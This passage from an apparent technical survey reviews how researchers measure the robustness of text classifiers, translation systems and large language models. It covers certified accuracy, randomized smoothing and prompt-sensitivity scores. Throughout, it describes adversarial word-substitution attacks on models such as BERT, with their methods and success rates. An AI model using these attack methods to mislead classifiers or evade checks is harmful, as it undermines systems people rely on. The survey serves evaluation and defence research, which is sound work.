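The variance rises with the share of replacements that change the label until that share reaches half, then falls. If the output is always 1 or −1 and a share p of the replacements change it, the variance is 4p(1 − p). That is 0.36 when a tenth of the replacements change the label, 1 when half do, and 0.36 when nine tenths do. The flip rate from the previous section avoids this problem because it compares each altered text with the original.

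A tester could use sensitivity to test a model by allowing only replacements that keep the correct label, so that any variance is unwanted. Alternatively, the tester could compare the sensitivity computed from the model's outputs with that computed from human labels. The first human check comes close to this. On the reasoning task, RoBERTa's figures were higher than those from human labels, which may mean that the model reacted to changes that people thought irrelevant. But averaging the annotators' labels also lowers the variance whenever they disagree, so the gap does not prove that the model reacted this way.

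### The smallest change that alters a label

The distance to failure of a text x, written d(x), is the smallest number of words that someone must replace with permitted synonyms to change the classifier's label. An attack that succeeds after changing five words shows only that d(x) is at most 5.

To establish a lower bound on the number of word changes needed to alter a classifier's output, a tester must try every version with fewer changes. For a text of 20 words with eight synonyms each, there are 160 versions with one word changed, 12,160 with two and 583,680 with three. Ruling out one-word and two-word failures therefore takes about 12,000 queries, while ruling out three-word failures as well takes about 596,000.

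Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, show how widely the number of changed words varies within one model. Their classifier correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered". For another review, the attack changed 15 words. In a count of changed words, replacing "found" with "discovered" counts the same as a much stranger substitution.

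*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that represent each word as a vector. For a text and a chosen set of its words, the maximal safe radius is the largest distance ε such that moving those words' vectors by up to ε never changes the label. La Malfa and colleagues divide this radius by the diameter of the vector space, so a value above 1 means that no replacement of those words, synonym or not, can change the label.

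Computing the radius exactly is NP-hard and impractical for networks of useful size, so La Malfa and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds instead. They found an upper bound by searching for a replacement that changes the label, trying up to 1,000 or 10,000 candidates for each word and discarding those with an unsuitable part of speech. The distance to any such replacement is at least the radius. They found a lower bound by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce if the vectors moved by up to ε, and looking for the largest ε at which the label was guaranteed not to change. The lower-bound calculation requires access to the network's internals, but the search requires only its outputs.

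The lower and upper bounds were far apart. For single-word replacements in short film reviews, with one common set of word vectors, they averaged 0.007 and 0.646 of the diameter. When the search found no harmful replacement, La Malfa and colleagues recorded the full diameter as the upper bound, which raises the average. The lower bound is cautious because it covers every point within the radius, including points that correspond to no word. Even so, the team proved for some long film reviews that replacing any single word with any other would not change the label.

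The radius is hard to compare across models. On the short reviews, the average lower bound fell from 0.278 with five-dimensional vectors to 0.002 with 100-dimensional ones. The radius also may not track meaning well. Vectors built from the words that appear nearby place "good" near "bad", since both occur in sentences like "the movie was good". A small radius may therefore reflect a boundary that the classifier should draw between words with different meanings. In one favourable review, the word "many" had a small radius, and replacing it with "worst" made the label negative. La Malfa and colleagues present this as confirmation that the network depends on the word, but a person might also read the review differently with "worst" in it.

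*Attackability.* Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance between whole texts instead. A sample's minimum perturbation is the smallest distance G(x, x′) between the original text x and any version x′ that the attack's rules permit and that changes the model's label. For the TextFooler attack, G is based on the similarity of word and sentence vectors. They call a text attackable if its minimum is below 0.15 and robust if it is above 0.35, and leave texts in between unclassified. The minimum is found by running an attack, which may miss a closer version that also changes the label, so it is again an upper bound on the true distance.

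Finding the smallest change that alters a classifier's output requires running the attack repeatedly on every text, so Raina and Gales trained a small network to predict the result from a model's internal representation of the text. They trained the network on three models and tested it on a fourth, scoring it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In identifying film reviews that were attackable on all four models, the network scored 0.281, compared with 0.110 for selecting the reviews on which the first three models were least confident.

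An attack can change a classifier's output even when the classifier was confident in the correct label. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had given the correct label more than 70 per cent confidence in 92 per cent of the cases where an attack later succeeded. For a classifier trained to resist synonym swaps, the figure was 14 per cent. Low confidence was a warning sign when researchers compressed a model, as labels with a small top margin were more likely to change.

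When Raina and Gales switched to the BAE attack, the detector lost its advantage and was no better than confidence at finding attackable texts. They also found almost no agreement between the two attacks' rankings of the same texts, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17. On BERT, four attacks each succeeded on between 64 and 81 per cent of the film reviews, and 96 per cent of the reviews were vulnerable to at least one of the four. Each attack permits different replacements, so a review that is hard to attack under one set of rules may be easy to attack under another.

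### Certified accuracy

Jia and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of texts in a test set that a model labels correctly in every version the permitted synonyms allow. The median film review in their data has 10³¹ such versions. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound, because it counts only the texts for which a calculation proves that the model mislabels no permitted version.

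The calculation is called interval bound propagation. For each word in the text, a program finds the smallest and largest value in each coordinate across the vectors of the word's permitted synonyms. From these ranges it computes the range of every quantity in the next layer of the network, and continues to the final scores. The text is certified if the correct label has the highest score at every point in the final range.

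Failure to certify a text does not show that an adversarial example exists, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the classifier outputs "positive" when the two coordinates add up to more than 0.5. Both words give a sum of 1, so swapping them cannot change the label. But the program treats each coordinate as ranging separately from 0 to 1, so it calculates that the sum could be anything from 0 to 2 and cannot certify the text.

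Jia and colleagues reduced this slack by training the network to keep its calculated ranges favourable. They compared this method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training texts. The figures below are percentages for one small network on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
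|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Training on the ranges | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are less than one point apart for the specially trained network, but they are 0.3 and 35.2 per cent for the network trained on altered copies. Computing the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The special training took two to four times as long, however, and accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81 per cent instead of 89. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, at most eight per word.

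Depth is a greater obstacle because the slack in the ranges accumulates from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable bound on BERT. That paper's own method certified 76.45 per cent on the same kind of film reviews. For much larger models, researchers have mostly turned to sampling, which treats the network as a black box.

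### The probability of failure under random changes

A tester can also measure how often a random change makes the model fail. The tester first chooses a distribution Q of altered versions of a text, such as those made by replacing each word with a randomly chosen synonym. The failure probability is the chance that the model mislabels a version drawn from Q. To estimate it, the tester draws N versions, runs the model on each, and divides the number of errors by N.

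The estimate takes N queries and can be too high or too low, by a wide margin when N is small. Four of the ten scores for the "painfully funny" review were negative, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 74 per cent for the true share. If a tester sees no errors in N samples, the failure probability is below about 3/N with the same confidence, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 samples.

A classifier with a low failure probability can still have adversarial examples, and an attacker needs only one. A 20-word text with eight synonyms per word has 12 billion billion versions, so a classifier that fails on 0.3 per cent of them fails on about 36 million billion.

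Sampling can nevertheless support a guarantee against the worst case if the tester changes the classifier. Randomized smoothing takes a vote: it creates many random versions of the input, has the model label each, and returns the most common label. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply this to large language models. Their procedure keeps s of a text's n words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with similar words. If an attacker has changed d words, the chance that at least one of them is among the words kept is

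Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. With two labels, the vote is safe against any d changed words if p − γΔ > 0.5, where p is the share of random versions that receive the winning label and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the meaning is after the replacement. Since p comes from a sample, the procedure uses the lower end of its confidence interval, and the guarantee holds only with the corresponding probability.

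If the procedure keeps four words of a 20-word text and γ = 1, one changed word gives Δ = 0.20, two give 0.37 and three give 0.51. If p is at least 0.95, subtracting these leaves at least 0.75, 0.58 and 0.44. Only the first two exceed 0.5, so the vote is certified against two changed words but not three. With γ = 0.5, the same vote would be certified against eight. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on whether the chosen γ is justified.

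The formula for Δ also assumes that an attacker's word has no influence once the procedure has removed it. That is true if the procedure leaves a blank, but seems less certain if it substitutes a synonym, as in *CluCERT*, because the attacker's word then affects which synonyms are available. Two further steps in *CluCERT* narrow what the guarantee covers. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words, and the certified number of changes refers to this shortened text. The procedure also groups the random versions by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group. In every case the guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying model may still misclassify the attacker's text in a single run.

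### When the output ought to change

A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has a sensitivity of zero and an unlimited safe radius, because no attack can change its output. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its certified accuracy is 50 per cent. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, an LSTM reacted too little to changes in its input to judge whether one passage implies another. Its estimated sensitivity stayed at about 0.5 for every input, and it did no better than chance.

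A model that gave the same answer after every permitted synonym swap, in every text, could not distinguish praise from complaint, because chains of synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its permitted synonyms, those to their own synonyms, and so on. This produced a single group of 19,122 words that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

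In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for this kind of failure. They used models that answer questions about a passage or reply that it contains no answer. One passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98 per cent probability. When Welbl and colleagues replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of the same answer rose to 99 per cent.

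They counted an attack as successful if the altered question received the old answer with a higher probability than before:

P(old answer | altered question) > P(old answer | original question)

This is stricter than requiring the answer to stay the same, because it excludes cases where the model became less sure. The search replaced names with other names of the same type, such as one place with another, for up to six rounds. It succeeded on 54.7 per cent of the questions BERT had answered and 34.5 per cent of those RoBERTa had answered. Replacing ordinary words with others of the same part of speech raised BERT's failure rate to as high as 95 per cent.

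In some of those successes, the model had made no error. Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of 100 and found that 84 per cent of the altered names, but only 51 per cent of the altered ordinary words, produced a sensible question that the old answer no longer fitted. If the 84 per cent held for all the altered names, BERT's true failure rate with names would be about 46 per cent. The search was not exhaustive, so apart from these invalid questions, the measured rate is a lower bound on the share of questions that are vulnerable.

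Training on altered questions labelled "no answer" lowered BERT's rate from 54.7 to 18.9 per cent. Welbl and colleagues report that this did not harm performance on the ordinary test, where the overall score stayed at 76.5. However, the score fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on questions without one, because the model had become more likely to say that there was no answer.

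Whether training against one kind of error causes the other is the subject of Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They call an example fickle if the model's label changes and the correct one does not, and obstinate if the correct label changes and the model's does not. With O(x) for the correct label of x, and starting from a text that the model labels correctly:

fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x)
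obstinate: f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

The fickle examples swap in synonyms, and the obstinate ones replace a single word with its antonym. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the other was to recognise duplicate questions. The table gives attack success rates for BERT, in per cent, after ordinary training and after three kinds of robust training. SAFER trains on random synonym swaps, A2T on synonym attacks, and the balanced method on synonyms and antonyms together.

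| Training | Inference: synonyms | Inference: antonyms | Duplicates: synonyms | Duplicates: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER made BERT much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate on both tasks, and RoBERTa showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that robust training teaches a model to give nearby texts the same label, but an antonym may be nearer than a synonym by the model's own measure of distance. The balanced method pulls synonym versions closer to the original and pushes antonym versions away. It cut antonym failures sharply, but its gain on synonyms was less than half of SAFER's.

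The trade-off is less general than the comparison with SAFER suggests. In Chen and colleagues' figures, A2T left BERT's antonym failures almost unchanged on inference and lowered them on duplicate questions, although they describe both SAFER and A2T as more vulnerable to obstinate examples. For RoBERTa, A2T raised antonym failures by one or two points. Chen and colleagues reported repeated runs for the other methods but not for A2T, so small differences mean little. When they added or removed a negation instead of using an antonym, they again found a trade-off for duplicate questions, but no significant one for inference.

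The antonym figures also rest on the assumption that the correct label changed. Chen and colleagues give an example where it would not. One sentence praises the weather and proposes going out to enjoy it. Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the proposal odd, but the sentence still supports the conclusion that people should do something outdoors. A model that keeps its label there is right, but the attack counts it as obstinate. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where they expected such cases to be rare, but did not have people relabel the altered texts.

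## Sensitivity of models that generate text

A classifier that resists harmless edits keeps giving the same label, but a translation program can word a correct translation in many ways. Its output should also change when the input's meaning changes. If an attack turns "he's very adversarial" into "he's very friendly", a good program will translate the new sentence differently. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* to argue that a test of translation must measure damage to the input as well as to the output.

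### Damage to the source and damage to the translation

Let x be a source sentence, x′ the altered version, y a human translation of x, and M(x) and M(x′) the program's translations. One score, s_src, gives the similarity of the two source sentences from 0 to 1. Another, s_tgt, gives the similarity of a translation to the human one. The relative loss in the translation is

d_tgt = (s_tgt(y, M(x)) − s_tgt(y, M(x′))) / s_tgt(y, M(x))

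or 0 if the new translation is at least as close to y as the old one. The attack succeeds if

S = s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt > 1

S exceeds 1 exactly when the translation's relative loss in score, d_tgt, is greater than the source's loss in similarity, 1 − s_src. Suppose the original translation scores 0.60 and the new one 0.30, which makes d_tgt 0.50. If the two source sentences have a similarity of 0.80, S is 1.30 and the attack succeeds. If their similarity is only 0.40, S is 0.90 and the attack fails, although the new translation still scores 0.30.

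Michel and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for people to rate similarity, from 0 (different meaning, or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (essentially equal meaning, and both sentences well formed). Because human ratings are slow and expensive, they also compared three automatic scores with human ratings of 900 French and 1,200 English sentence pairs. The ratings correlated best with chrF, which counts the character sequences that two sentences share. The correlation was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for the more common BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases.

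With correlations of this size, chrF scores can be misleading for a single sentence. One attack turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation omitted the month, but its chrF score was no lower, presumably because the human translation also began with "This is". The chrF similarity between the two French sentences was only 0.54, though a French reader would easily understand the misspelled one. S was therefore 0.54 and the attack counted as a failure, but a human rater might well have called it a success.

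The averages are more informative. In the table, each attack replaced three words per sentence in a French-to-English program.

| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Loss in translation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the ten words with the nearest vectors | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translations, but it replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "construisant" (building), for example. Letter swaps did almost as much damage and preserved more of the source. They were the only attack with an average S consistently above 1, though chrF may have favoured them because it compares characters. By METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches, the nearest-word attack preserved more of the source than letter swaps did in Czech and German, but not in French.

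Michel and colleagues also found that the distinction matters for training. They trained one model only on sentences from the unrestricted attack, paired with the original translations. Its chrF score on ordinary French sentences fell from 55.67 to 53.39, and it was no more robust to letter swaps. A model trained on letter swaps scored 55.60 on ordinary sentences, almost unchanged, and the letter-swap attack reduced its score by 15.7 per cent, down from 23.6 per cent without this training.

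Adding the two scores treats a loss in the source and a loss in the translation as interchangeable. An attack that removes 50 per cent of the source's similarity and 51 per cent of the translation's passes the test, even though it badly damaged the source sentence. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and using S only where a single figure is necessary. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used the same comparison for English-to-Russian translation. None of its attacks had a high success rate. The paper attributes this to the models' design and the size of their training data, but weak attacks would give the same result.

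### What each measure of prompt sensitivity requires

A large language model receives its task as a prompt, which usually combines a question with instructions. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's answers or scores change when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. Researchers often vary only the template, the fixed text around the question. For example, one template may include "Please answer the following question", while another may end with "Answer:".

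The measures in use require different things of the tester:

| Measure | Correct answers? | Access to the model | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread or standard deviation | Yes | Answers | Accuracy under each template |
| Rank correlation | Yes | Answers from several models | Order of the models under each template |
| PromptSensiScore | Yes, or quality scores | Answers | Correctness or quality of answers to the same question |
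| Sensitivity | No | Answers | Labels given to the same text |
| Consistency | Yes | Answers | Labels given to different texts of one class |
| POSIX | No | Probabilities of whole responses | Probability of a response under different prompts |
| Interaction-based score | Yes | Probabilities with words hidden | Contributions of word combinations |
| Taylor bound | Usually | Internal states and gradients | Internal states under two prompts |

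### Scores based on correctness

The spread is a model's highest accuracy under any template minus its lowest. According to the review of earlier work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Melanie Sclar and colleagues' FormatSpread measures the spread across changes in separators, capital letters and spacing. Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over 100 templates isn't comparable with one over ten. The standard deviation depends less on the number of templates because it uses every template's accuracy rather than just the two extremes.

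Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use the standard deviation and also ask whether different templates put models in the same order. For K models, Spearman's rank correlation between two templates is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8 and reversing the whole order gives −1. The result depends on which models the tester includes. Two models of nearly equal accuracy can change places after a negligible change in their scores, while much stronger or weaker models keep their places and raise the correlation.

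These measures use totals, so gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each question separately. Y(p) is 1 if the model answers correctly under prompt p and 0 otherwise. A question's score is the average of |Y(p) − Y(q)| over all pairs of prompts, and the PromptSensiScore is the average of these scores over all questions. It is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce one right answer and one wrong one on a random question.

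Twelve prompts give 66 pairs. If 11 answers are right and one is wrong, 11 of the pairs disagree, so the question scores 0.17. An even split gives 36 disagreeing pairs and the maximum score of 0.55. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard an average below 0.1 as high robustness. An average of exactly 0.1 could mean that 60 per cent of the questions each had one answer that differed from the rest, or that 18 per cent had an even split and the others had the same result on every prompt.

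The tests covered eight open models released in 2023 and 2024, from the Llama 3, Qwen1.5, InternLM2 and Mistral families. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive, but two much smaller models, InternLM2 7B and Llama 3 8B, came next, and Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes had similar sensitivity scores. Sensitivity also depended on the task. Qwen1.5 14B had low sensitivity on common-sense questions but was the most sensitive of all the models on competition mathematics. Models were less sensitive when they were more confident in the correct answer.

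For open-ended requests, Zhuo and colleagues replaced correctness with a quality score from GPT-4. Five of the models showed low sensitivity on requests that drew on established knowledge, such as fixing a computer problem, and higher sensitivity on coding and creative writing.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, object that scores based on accuracy ignore changes among wrong answers. If one model gave the same wrong answer under every prompt and another gave a different wrong answer each time, both would have an accuracy of zero throughout and a PromptSensiScore of zero.

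### Scores based on answers and their probabilities

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure changes in a model's labels without asking which label is correct. They have a model classify a text x under Q rewordings of the instructions and average the results into a distribution p(y | x) over the C possible labels. The sensitivity for that text is the normalised entropy

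S(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

Sensitivity is 0 if every wording gives the same label and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the labels. If seven of ten wordings give "positive" and three give "negative", the entropy is 0.61, and dividing by ln 2 gives a sensitivity of 0.88. In a task with six labels, the same 7 to 3 split gives only 0.34, because the entropy is divided by ln 6. Sensitivities from tasks with different numbers of labels are therefore hard to compare.

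The formula isolates the effect of wording only if the model gives a definite answer to each prompt. Suppose a model's probabilities are 70 per cent "positive" and 30 per cent "negative" under every wording. The wording has no effect, but the averaged distribution is also 70 to 30, so the sensitivity is still 0.88. Subtracting the average entropy under the individual prompts would remove this uncertainty. Errica and colleagues largely avoided the problem by setting the models to give nearly the same answer each time.

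Their second measure, consistency, compares two texts x and x′ that have the same correct label:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

If one text receives a 7 to 3 split and the other 9 to 1, the consistency is 0.8. If the second split is 3 to 7, it is 0.6. A high value means rewording affects the texts of a class in similar ways, so one change to the prompt may correct many errors. The answers can still be wrong, since a model that always gave the same wrong label would have a consistency of 1. The published average also pairs each text with itself, which always scores 1 and inflates the figure for small classes.

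Errica and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B (2024), Mixtral 8x7B (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) and GPT-4o (August 2024 version) on five classification tasks. With a simple prompt, Mixtral's sensitivity on one three-label task was 0.203, compared with 0.018 for Llama 3. A detailed description of each label lowered Mixtral's sensitivity to 0.013.

In another task, the models classified questions by the kind of answer they called for, and Llama 3's ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When did the Hindenberg crash?" The correct category was "Number", which the simple prompt did not explain. After Errica and colleagues added a sentence explaining it, the correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They found the problem by ranking the questions by sensitivity, which requires no labels. The result also shows that high sensitivity can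 come from unclear instructions, which a better prompt can fix.

*POSIX.* Chatterjee and colleagues compare probabilities, which can change even when the answer does not. A model receives N prompts x₁, …, x_N with the same intent and gives the responses y₁, …, y_N. The score for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log (P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. POSIX is the average of ψ over the dataset. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2 under one prompt, and 0.4 and 0.6 under another. It answers A, then B. A's probability differs by a factor of two between the prompts and B's by a factor of three, so ψ = (ln 2 + ln 3)/2 = 0.90. If A instead had a probability of 0.9 under the first prompt and 0.6 under the second, the model would answer A both times, but ψ would still be 0.41.

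"POSIX: A Prompt Sensitivity Index For Large Language Models" reports scores for the base and chat versions of four open models, Llama 2 7B (2023), Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024) and OLMo 7B (2024). On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had the largest effect on all eight versions, with scores from 0.81 to 1.67. Scores for spelling errors were no higher than 0.53. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect on six of the eight.

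The models could have scored high for templates without changing their answers. If one template leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write out the text of option B, each response may be improbable under the other template, even though both give the same answer. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, and they count this as sensitivity.

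### Changes inside the model

The scores described so far use only what comes out of a model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, instead measure how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the output. They hide every possible subset of the words in turn and record v, the log-odds of the correct answer. The interaction effect of a set of words S is the part of v that appears only when all of them are visible:

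I_S = Σ over all subsets S′ of S of (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

One example is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. Suppose the score v is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible, and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction effect is then 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. The sum of all the effects and the score with every word hidden equals the model's original output.

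The interaction-based prompt sensitivity, or IPS, compares the effects under two templates, I and I′. After rescaling them so that the largest is 1, it keeps those above 0.1 under either template and averages their relative change:

IPS = average of |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2)

Each term lies between 0 and 2. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in one template, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives a term of 0.03. The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives a term of 2. Any change of sign gives a term of 2, however small the effects are.

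The study tested 50 open models released between 2023 and 2025, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, with five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral 7B v0.3. An effect that grew to four and a half times its original size would score about 1.27, so even the best score reflects large changes inside the model. In the study's case studies, 60 to 80 per cent of the main interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

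IPS was lower for models trained on instructions, larger models, models that use all their parameters for every token, and prompts with worked examples. In each case, the decrease came mostly from combinations of a few words, while combinations of many words remained unstable. This may be partly due to the formula, because calculating the effect of a ten-word combination involves adding and subtracting 1,024 separate outputs, and small changes in each can accumulate. The method also requires a lot of computation for long questions because it must hide every combination of words.

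Chatterjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither more parameters nor training on instructions reliably lowers POSIX. For OLMo 7B, training on instructions raised POSIX for spelling errors from 0.20 to 0.53. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right. A single worked example lowered sensitivity in both studies and in Zhuo and colleagues' tests.

*A bound from a Taylor expansion.* Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, ask how far two prompts with the same meaning drift apart inside a model. At each layer, a list of numbers h, the hidden state, represents the prompt. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for two prompts and y is a possible next token, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

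log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ log P describes how fast the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log P(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The right-hand side is an upper bound only as far as the approximation holds. Liu and Chu drop the remaining terms of the expansion because they assume that the hidden states are close, but in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between them grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The difference can also be small when the bound is large, because the two vectors may point in unrelated directions.

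The bound seems to rise with sensitivity. Liu and Chu tested 11 small models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023), Qwen1.5 (2024) and Llama 3.2 (2024) series, and within each series, models with a larger average bound had a higher PromptSensiScore. They also copied the hidden state of one prompt into the processing of the other. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probabilities differed by 2.49 before copying, a factor of 12 in probability. Copying a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and three quarters of the way through, to 0.73. Replacing one prompt's state with the other's should reduce the difference somewhat, so the experiment confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state but doesn't explain why it arises.

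### Unstable models or unstable scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. In many multiple-choice tests, the marking program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. For open questions, a program often checks for a fixed format or counts words shared with the correct answer. A new template can lead a model to express the same answer differently, and such a program may then mark it wrong.

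To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates. Four were open models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2 7B. Three were proprietary: GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025). They scored the answers with the usual rules, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 0.28 with rule-based scoring to 0.005 with the model as judge. The average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

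The result on a set of competition mathematics problems supports their explanation particularly well. The marking rules for these problems already recognised equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 under both the rules and the judge. A careful marking program can therefore give stable results without a judge.

The improvement in rankings was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation among the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90, but that figure includes the three proprietary models, and mixing stronger and weaker models makes a ranking look more stable.

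The human annotation gives the best evidence about individual answers. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma 2 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1 mini on the others.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
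| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| MATH | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But correctness changed under at least one template for 27 per cent of all questions and 48 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's scores from the judge had a standard deviation of half a percentage point, correctness changed for 14 per cent of questions. The averages were stable because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

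Twelve templates provide many chances for one answer to differ, so these percentages overstate the effect of a single rewording. The paper's agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, allows a fairer estimate. If κ is the kappa and p the share of correct answers, two randomly chosen templates disagree about correctness on a share

(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

of the questions. Since 2p(1 − p) is at most 0.5, the combined kappa of 0.81 means that they disagree on at most 9 per cent. That is a PromptSensiScore below 0.1, within Zhuo and colleagues' limit for high robustness. For GPQA Diamond, the kappa of 0.67 allows up to 16 per cent, and the 48 per cent of questions that changed imply at least 8. Hua and colleagues are therefore right that sensitivity is much lower than the standard deviation of 0.28 suggested, but a person who asks one difficult question still runs some risk that the wording decides whether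 the answer is right.

A judge can also introduce variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.005 when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity before relying on it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models compared pairs of responses to ten questions under two equivalent prompts. The response that a judge preferred in most trials changed between the two prompts in five of 20 cases. Choosing the better of two responses is probably harder than comparing an answer with a known correct one, so this rate may not apply to Hua and colleagues' judge.

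Part of the dispute depends on how the answer will be used. If a researcher wants to know whether a model can solve science problems, a marking program that rejects a correct answer because of its format is at fault. But when another program has to read the answer, the model must also get the format right. Errica and colleagues wrote for software developers in this second situation, whose programs can fail after a slight change to a prompt.

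### Ordinary rewording and the worst wording

Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write paraphrases and did not select them for causing errors. Searching for the worst wording can give a very different result, even with the same set of prompts.

Let Y(q, t) be 1 if the model answers question q correctly under wording t. A tester can report three accuracies:

average accuracy = mean over q and t of Y(q, t)
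accuracy of the worst template = min over t of (mean over q of Y(q, t))
worst-case accuracy = mean over q of (min over t of Y(q, t))

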